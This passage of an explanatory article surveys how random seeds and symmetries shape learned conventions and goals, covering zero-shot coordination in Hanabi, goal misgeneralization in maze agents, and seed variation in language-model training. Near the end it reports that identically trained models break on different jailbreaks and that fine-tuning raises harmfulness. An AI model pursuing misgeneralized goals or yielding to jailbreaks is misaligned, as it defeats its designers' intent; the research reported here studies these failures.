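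This difference is large for such a small experiment, but the players came from a single club, and the bots may have differed in more than their use of other-play. The seed also doesn't explain why the self-play bot did so badly with people, because that bot, which the researchers had selected for its cross-play score, averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only by seed. Much of its strategy was apparently common to many seeds but unfamiliar to people.

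### Conventions that survive relabelling

With other-play, the network has to learn the symmetry from shuffled examples. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) builds the symmetry into the network instead. The method runs the network on several recoloured versions of a situation, translates each output back into the original colours, and averages the results. Applying it to Hu and colleagues' other-play agents, with ten of the 120 colour permutations, raised the cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48, so other-play had not made the agents fully symmetric.

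For the SAD agents, the same treatment raised the score only from 2.52 to 3.61. These agents could still have relied heavily on colour codes, because averaging removes a code without replacing it with anything useful. In the lever game, averaging a policy of pulling lever 3 over all relabellings produces an agent that picks one of the nine interchangeable levers at random. An agent has to train under the symmetry to discover the tenth. Averaging also leaves in place conventions that treat all colours alike.

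*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) extends other-play to relabellings of actions and observations that turn high-scoring policies into other high-scoring policies, even if they change the course of the game. Suppose one pair of matching actions earns a reward immediately and another earns the same reward a step later. Swapping the pairs isn't a task symmetry, but two runs can still settle on different pairs. A program can learn such relabellings by trial and error, so the designer doesn't need to know them in advance.

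In Hanabi, self-play agents in this study averaged 4.02 with partners they had not trained with. Other-play raised the score to 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations and to 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. The larger gain from learned relabellings is further evidence that many incompatible conventions have nothing to do with colour. The results were less impressive in Overcooked V2, a cooking game, where the cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8 but the self-play score fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two narrowed mainly because the agents did worse with their own partners.

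Treutlein and colleagues found a tie that neither method can break. Two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, and see each other's choice after the first round. They score 1 in a round if they match and −1 if they don't. Strangers have to choose at random in round one. If they don't match, they can only guess again. If they do match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan gives an expected total of 0.5. But if one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they never match in round two after matching in round one, and the expected total is −0.5.

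Relabelling the levers leaves both plans, repeating and switching, unchanged. The plans are equally good, but relabelling cannot turn one into the other, so symmetry does not determine how likely each is to be chosen. Other-play produced both in different training runs. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play is the best method for designers who cannot agree on labels, but their proof assumed that only one plan could be best. A third lever removes this tie, because after a match only repeating singles out one lever. After a mismatch, both players can move to the lever that neither has used.

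Treutlein and colleagues' solution is a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a second network whose fixed random weights all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. In experiments, this brought cross-play close to the best possible result. The choice is still arbitrary, because a different scoring network could favour the other plan. Treutlein and colleagues consider agreeing on a network beforehand contrary to the aim of coordinating without prior arrangements. They suggest that a preference for simplicity would be a less arbitrary reason to choose repeating.

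### Keeping the policy from splitting

Another approach is to prevent the split during training. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's actions are. Let α be the weight of this bonus. In a one-round game with two levers, where a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0, suppose both players pull the left lever with probability x. According to *Expected Return Symmetries*, the equilibria satisfy

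x = σ((2x − 1)/α),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One solution is always x = 1/2. If α is greater than 1/2, it is the only one. As α falls below 1/2, this equilibrium becomes unstable and two others appear on either side of it. At α = 0.4, they are at about 0.86 and 0.14. This is a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation in the agents' behaviour, with 1/2 − α in the role of r.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every finite cooperative game has a threshold above which gradient flow leads from any initialization to the same policy, one that respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers agents that store separate action probabilities for every possible history, not neural networks. The policy may be very random, so after training the agent always takes its most probable action.

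In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score of ordinary self-play agents from 15.45 to 24.45, while their self-play score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The two-player result beat all earlier methods designed for coordination with unfamiliar partners. Whether the seed matters can therefore depend on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons.

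High entropy does not solve every game. When both players in the ten-lever game act almost at random, each has about a 10% chance of matching the other, whichever lever they pick. A lever that pays 1 is then worth about 0.1, and the tenth lever, which pays 0.9, is worth about 0.09. The symmetric policy therefore ranks the tenth lever last, and the other nine tie as its most probable actions.

Forkel and colleagues describe another game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, but "on" could mean either animal. She can also show Bob the animal, which loses points. When showing it lost 3 points, agents trained with high entropy learned this safe option, for a total of 7. When it lost 8, showing the animal would still have earned 2 points overall,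 but Alice learned to end the game early for 1 point because Bob acted so randomly during training that she couldn't rely on him to name an animal he had seen.

### Something to coordinate on

Removing arbitrary conventions does not help agents coordinate with strangers if nothing else distinguishes the options. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents have seven steps to look at five cards and then have to choose the same one. Self-play agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 20% of the time, the chance rate, with strangers. Other-play agents were at chance with both, because the shuffling had removed every convention they could have used.

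MATE, a method from Benintendi and colleagues, combines other-play with a signal of where the partner is looking, and trains each agent to look at the objects its partner will attend to. The agents gradually converged on one card and succeeded in 87% of games with their own partners and 82% with unfamiliar ones. Removing any one of other-play, the partner's signal or the training on objects reduced success with unfamiliar partners to chance. The choice of card is still arbitrary, but the agents make it together during the game instead of learning it in separate training runs. They still need a common way to share and interpret attention. The method also requires software that identifies the relevant objects during training, and it has been tested only between AI agents.

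Words can also provide cues, but different agents may follow different ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked when it played with itself, but GPT-5.2, in Bob's role, took the light to mean a dog. Each model justified its own code as the usual or natural one.

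Some models that wrote their strategies as computer code tried to rely on alphabetical order. They correctly put "cat" before "dog" but wrongly put "on" before "off", so they switched the light on for a cat. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which led to the opposite code. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

In another game, the models could match on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Each model had a systematic preference, comparable to a bias term h, rather than choosing as if by a fair draw among nine identical levers, but the two models preferred different levers.

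Hayler and colleagues also added a short instruction telling the models to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent one could replace. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different models then consistently chose to show the animal. The instruction hindered play in games where players had to develop a convention as they went along, because the models kept choosing the safe option.

### Goal or means

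In the ordinary sense, all the Hanabi agents have the same goal, to score points, and they use their codes to achieve it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, follow the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution. On this view, people drive on the right because others do, and would change sides if everyone else did.

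Fukushima and Puphal tested how much Hanabi agents depend on particular conventions. They calculated how often played cards would fail if players used only the information that the rules guarantee. The agents that relied most on conventions failed about 22 percentage points less often. The researchers then prevented the agents from playing cards in one situation where conventions were especially useful. The score fell little more than when they blocked equally frequent plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking plays in several such situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the reductions from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77. One would expect this pattern if the conventions were a means to an end, since the agents could often reach the same end another way.

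An agent's goal is harder to identify in the lever game. Suppose an agent has learned in self-play to pull lever 3, and now plays many rounds with a partner who always pulls lever 7. If the agent pulls lever 3 to match its partner, it should switch once it sees the partner's choices. If it has simply learned to pull lever 3, it will keep doing so. Both kinds of agent earn full marks in self-play, because the partner there always pulls lever 3 too.

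Matching the partner and pulling lever 3 are therefore training-equivalent goals, and no symmetry of the game turns one into the other. Symmetry gives each of the nine levers the same chance of becoming the convention, but it does not determine how likely the agent is to keep pulling its lever when doing so is no longer rewarded. Training with partners who use different levers would separate the two goals, just as moving the cheese separates it from the corner.

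## Agents and language models that differ only by seed

To find out whether the seed can determine an agent's goal, an experimenter has to train many agents that differ only by seed and test them in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior. This is feasible for small agents in simple mazes but much harder for language models, where most of the evidence is about grammar, opinions and biases rather than goals.

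### A yellow line and a yellow gem

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. The result was consistent across seeds, so it looked like a systematic preference for colour over shape.

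In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this set-up. The software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines vanish about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent could not have seen the red line.

They built a simpler maze with pure colours and no dead ends, in which both objects were always visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. For each condition they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels.

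Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object an agent reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so short episodes show that an agent is competent even if its choice is unexpected. Agents stepped on an invisible second object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

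The first 100 agents trained in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive colour. Each image is made of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the line from training, while the yellow gem has the wrong shape. In the red channel, the gem is visible but the green line is not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that rely on the green channel choose the green line, and agents that rely on the red channel choose the gem. The apparent choice between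 colour and shape would then mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of channel. Shape must still play some part, because an agent that responded only to brightness in the green channel would have no reason to prefer the green line to the gem.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, where the yellow line shows up only in the red and green channels. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they divided roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. If the channel explains the other choices too, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and the first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second, a weaker fit than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it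 may have learned about both shape and colour.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when each of the two lines was visible in only one channel. Two more did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

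Each agent played 1,000 levels per pair, so the preference for the white gem was not a measurement error. But one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched many measures for unusual agents, so they were likely to find some.

### Red and green as two branches

One can interpret Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results in terms of symmetry, though they do not discuss bifurcations. Swapping the red and green channels leaves a yellow line on a black background unchanged, and the usual random initializations favour neither channel. If the swap also leaves the rest of the image unchanged, agents that rely on red and agents that rely on green should therefore be equally common.

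On this reading, a textured background acts as a bias term h because it does not use the three channels equally. The textures seem to have favoured the green channel, since most agents ignored the red line but many went to the green one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek used plain grey backgrounds instead, the difference between red and green lines disappeared, although more agents lost some of their competence.

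The symmetry on black backgrounds is probably not exact. Agents that preferred the red line were somewhat less competent than those that preferred the green line, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent. With 100 agents, even a 50-50 split would be compatible with a true probability of preferring red anywhere between about 40% and 60%.

The indifferent agents are a bigger problem for this interpretation, because a pitchfork leaves few systems between its branches. The results look more like the two-cue model with L = 2, in which growth preserves a random lead without amplifying it, so agents end up with a wide range of mixtures.

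The seed also changed the training levels, so the choice of channel may not depend on the initial weights. Retraining an agent from the same weights on different levels would help test this. One could also train a mirrored copy on the same levels, with the initial weights for red and green swapped, to see whether its preference reverses.

Another experiment produced an even split without any symmetry between channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible only in the red channel, on a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. But when they gave these agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each. They don't explain this result. If training made little use of the green channel, the weights that read it may have stayed close to their random initial values, which would affect how each agent responded to the green in the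 yellow line.

### A goal or a way of seeing

Judged by behaviour, an agent that relies on the red channel has a different goal from one that relies on the green channel, because it competently goes to a different object. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows a fixed program without a goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, but the agent collects little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized. One can then calculate which rewards best fit the path. For an agent that relies on the red channel, a reward for reaching red things might fit well.

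However, an agent may choose the gem because it cannot detect the green line, even if it is looking for lines as its designer intended. Testing the agent with only a green line in the maze could help to distinguish this from a real preference. If the agent goes straight to the line, then it can see the line, and its choice of the gem is a real preference. If it wanders around, the problem is perception. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

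The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* had preferences over a wider range of objects. They learned to reach one of 12 coloured shapes, or two of them in succession, and then faced 276 pairs made from 24 objects. Half of these objects had colours or shapes that were new to the agents. Scores assigned to each object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the original maze result. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked.

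A model with only a few parameters could predict these preferences well from the sequence of training tasks, which suggests that chance played a limited role. But the main analysis used only one agent for each of 108 sequences, so it does not show how much two seeds would differ after the same training. The study also left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one channel and were expected to give symmetric results. Symmetry justifies this omission for averages over many seeds, but not for individual agents.

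### Underspecified rules

The mazes are examples of a general problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues documented in several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They retrained models with different seeds and found that performance on ordinary test data could stay the same while performance on other kinds of data changed. Training is underspecified in such cases because it does not determine how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for training-equivalent goals.

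A small change in the data can remove much of the ambiguity. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, and agents learned to run to the right. When the coin was elsewhere, they generally ignored it. Placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

Some language models split clearly between two rules when only the seed changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to turn statements into questions. One can turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving either the auxiliary verb of the main clause or the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the main-clause rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training data contained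 only questions that fit both rules.

The researchers trained models with 80 different seeds in each setting. In one setting, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, while some scored 0%, meaning they consistently applied the wrong rule. A statistical test confirmed that the distribution of results had more than one peak. The peaks also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so they were not caused by all-or-nothing scoring.

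This is closer to a choice between goals than most results on language models, because both groups of models learned a rule and applied it consistently. But no relabelling turns one grammatical rule into the other, so there is no reason to expect equal odds. The odds depended on the share of other training sentences that encouraged each rule. When the share that encouraged the main-clause rule reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, though some models scored 0% while others scored between 80% and 100%. Some seeds learned the wrong rule even when all these sentences encouraged the main-clause rule.

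The smaller, three-layer models formed a single group that scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently. The change from one group to two as models get larger resembles an imperfect pitchfork, with size as r. The resemblance is loose because each model has a fixed size and does not go through this change during training.

Two peaks can also mean that some runs succeeded and others failed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes, some models could also add 40-digit numbers and others could not. The researchers also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to random weights, and trained 80 such versions on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data consisted of questions, some versions learned to answer in the right format and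 others scored close to zero. This split did not show in their losses on the training mixture, which formed a single smooth peak.

This kind of split disappears with enough data or capacity. When questions made up more than 20% of the training data, all 80 versions learned the format. So did all 80 versions of a model three times as large when questions made up 10%.

### Repeating a whole training run

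Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model many times. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy and the main phases of learning were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, were clear outliers, with sudden rises in loss and drops in accuracy. Statistics of their weights began to deviate long before their accuracy fell. Training failed in these two runs, so they are not evidence of a second, equally good solution.

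Models with similar accuracy still answered many questions differently. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with this kappa would agree on about 62% of the questions. But the models were small, and on several of the tests even the largest did no better than chance, so many of the disagreements may be different guesses.

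No study seems to have compared the goals of large language models across full training runs yet. The closest is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), who gave models from 75 pretraining runs the same safety training. They found that which requests a model refuses depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data. Repeating a run from the same seed changed which requests the model refused almost as much as using a new seed did.

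The seed therefore did not determine the outcome. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so two runs with the same seed can differ by tiny rounding errors. These errors were apparently enough to produce a noticeably different model, much as changing a single initial weight was enough for an image classifier.

### Variation after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute to repeat, and most studies of seeds and values vary only this stage. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They then calculated an agreement score, the number of answers that matched the Democratic majority divided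 by the number that matched either party's majority.

When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, its score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mix of answers in the training data. The models tended to exaggerate imbalances in the data, scoring 0.72 when 60% of the answers were Democratic and 0.26 when 40% were.

The seed had a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues repeated the political experiments with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the initial values of the small set of weights added for fine-tuning, and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning. They did not repeat pretraining. For each combination of model and training method, they calculated the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, then took the root mean square over the 11 mixtures. The results ranged from 0.012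 to 0.076.

A pitchfork would be clearest with perfectly balanced data, where some seeds might produce a strongly Democratic model and others a strongly Republican one. The averages alone do not rule this out, since if all the variation behind a value of 0.076 came from the balanced mixture, the standard deviation there would be about 0.25. But in most cases the models that Liu and colleagues trained on balanced data scored close to 0.5. Their results look more like a single well with low curvature, in which a small bias shifts the equilibrium a long way without creating a second branch.

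The order of training also affected the result, so a model's final preference can depend on its history even when the seed matters little. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour one answer over another. When Liu and colleagues used it with balanced data on a model that already had a political preference, the preference hardly changed. A second round of supervised fine-tuning with balanced data brought the model close to neutral.

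Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose a higher number after seeing a high one. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each. On average, bias strength varied slightly more across seeds than knowledge test scores did. Some biases were stable, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

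To compare fine-tuning with pretraining, Itzhak and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the other's original fine-tuning data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But they did not repeat either model's pretraining, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining data and architecture from those of chance.

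Safety can vary in the same gradual way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case, with some variation among five seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This difference could affect a comparison between two products, but a range of scores does not show that two kinds of model exist.

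A standard deviation doesn't show whether runs have split between two goals. If half of the runs score 0.45 and half score 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.05, the same as for a bell curve with most runs near 0.5. Telling these apart requires the whole distribution, which takes many runs. With three seeds, an even split between two goals goes unnoticed a quarter of the time, because all three runs end on the same side. If one goal comes up in only 10% of runs, the split goes unnoticed 73% of the time with three seeds, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer goal at least once. For a goal that comes up in 1 in 500 runs, the same chance takes about 1,500 runs.

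### Where different runs agree

Some differences between seeds have no effect on behaviour. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a two-layer language model with 3 million weights from four seeds. For each of many tokens in context, they measured how strongly each of the model's 16 attention heads was involved in predicting the token, and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. The seeds used different heads for tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, but the four maps looked very similar, with the same types of token in the same regions, and developed similarly during training.

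Heads within a layer are interchangeable, like hidden units, but the similar maps suggest that the architecture and the data largely determine how the model organizes its predictions. Wang and colleagues caution that this may not hold for larger models and that their mapping method can distort distances. The maps describe how the models process ordinary text, so two models with similar maps could still behave differently in situations where training did not determine their behavior.

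Models can also agree when the task gives them no reason to. If someone asks for a random number, every number in the range is an equally good answer. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models became worse at such tasks after alignment training because they settled on a few particular answers. The paper reports that the base model of one family could be used to predict which answer an aligned model from a different family would settle on. It attributes the choice to the task and the data, not to the individual model. If the seed had determined the answer, two families trained separately would have agreed only by chance. Some numbers are much more common than others in human writing, even though they are equally good answers.
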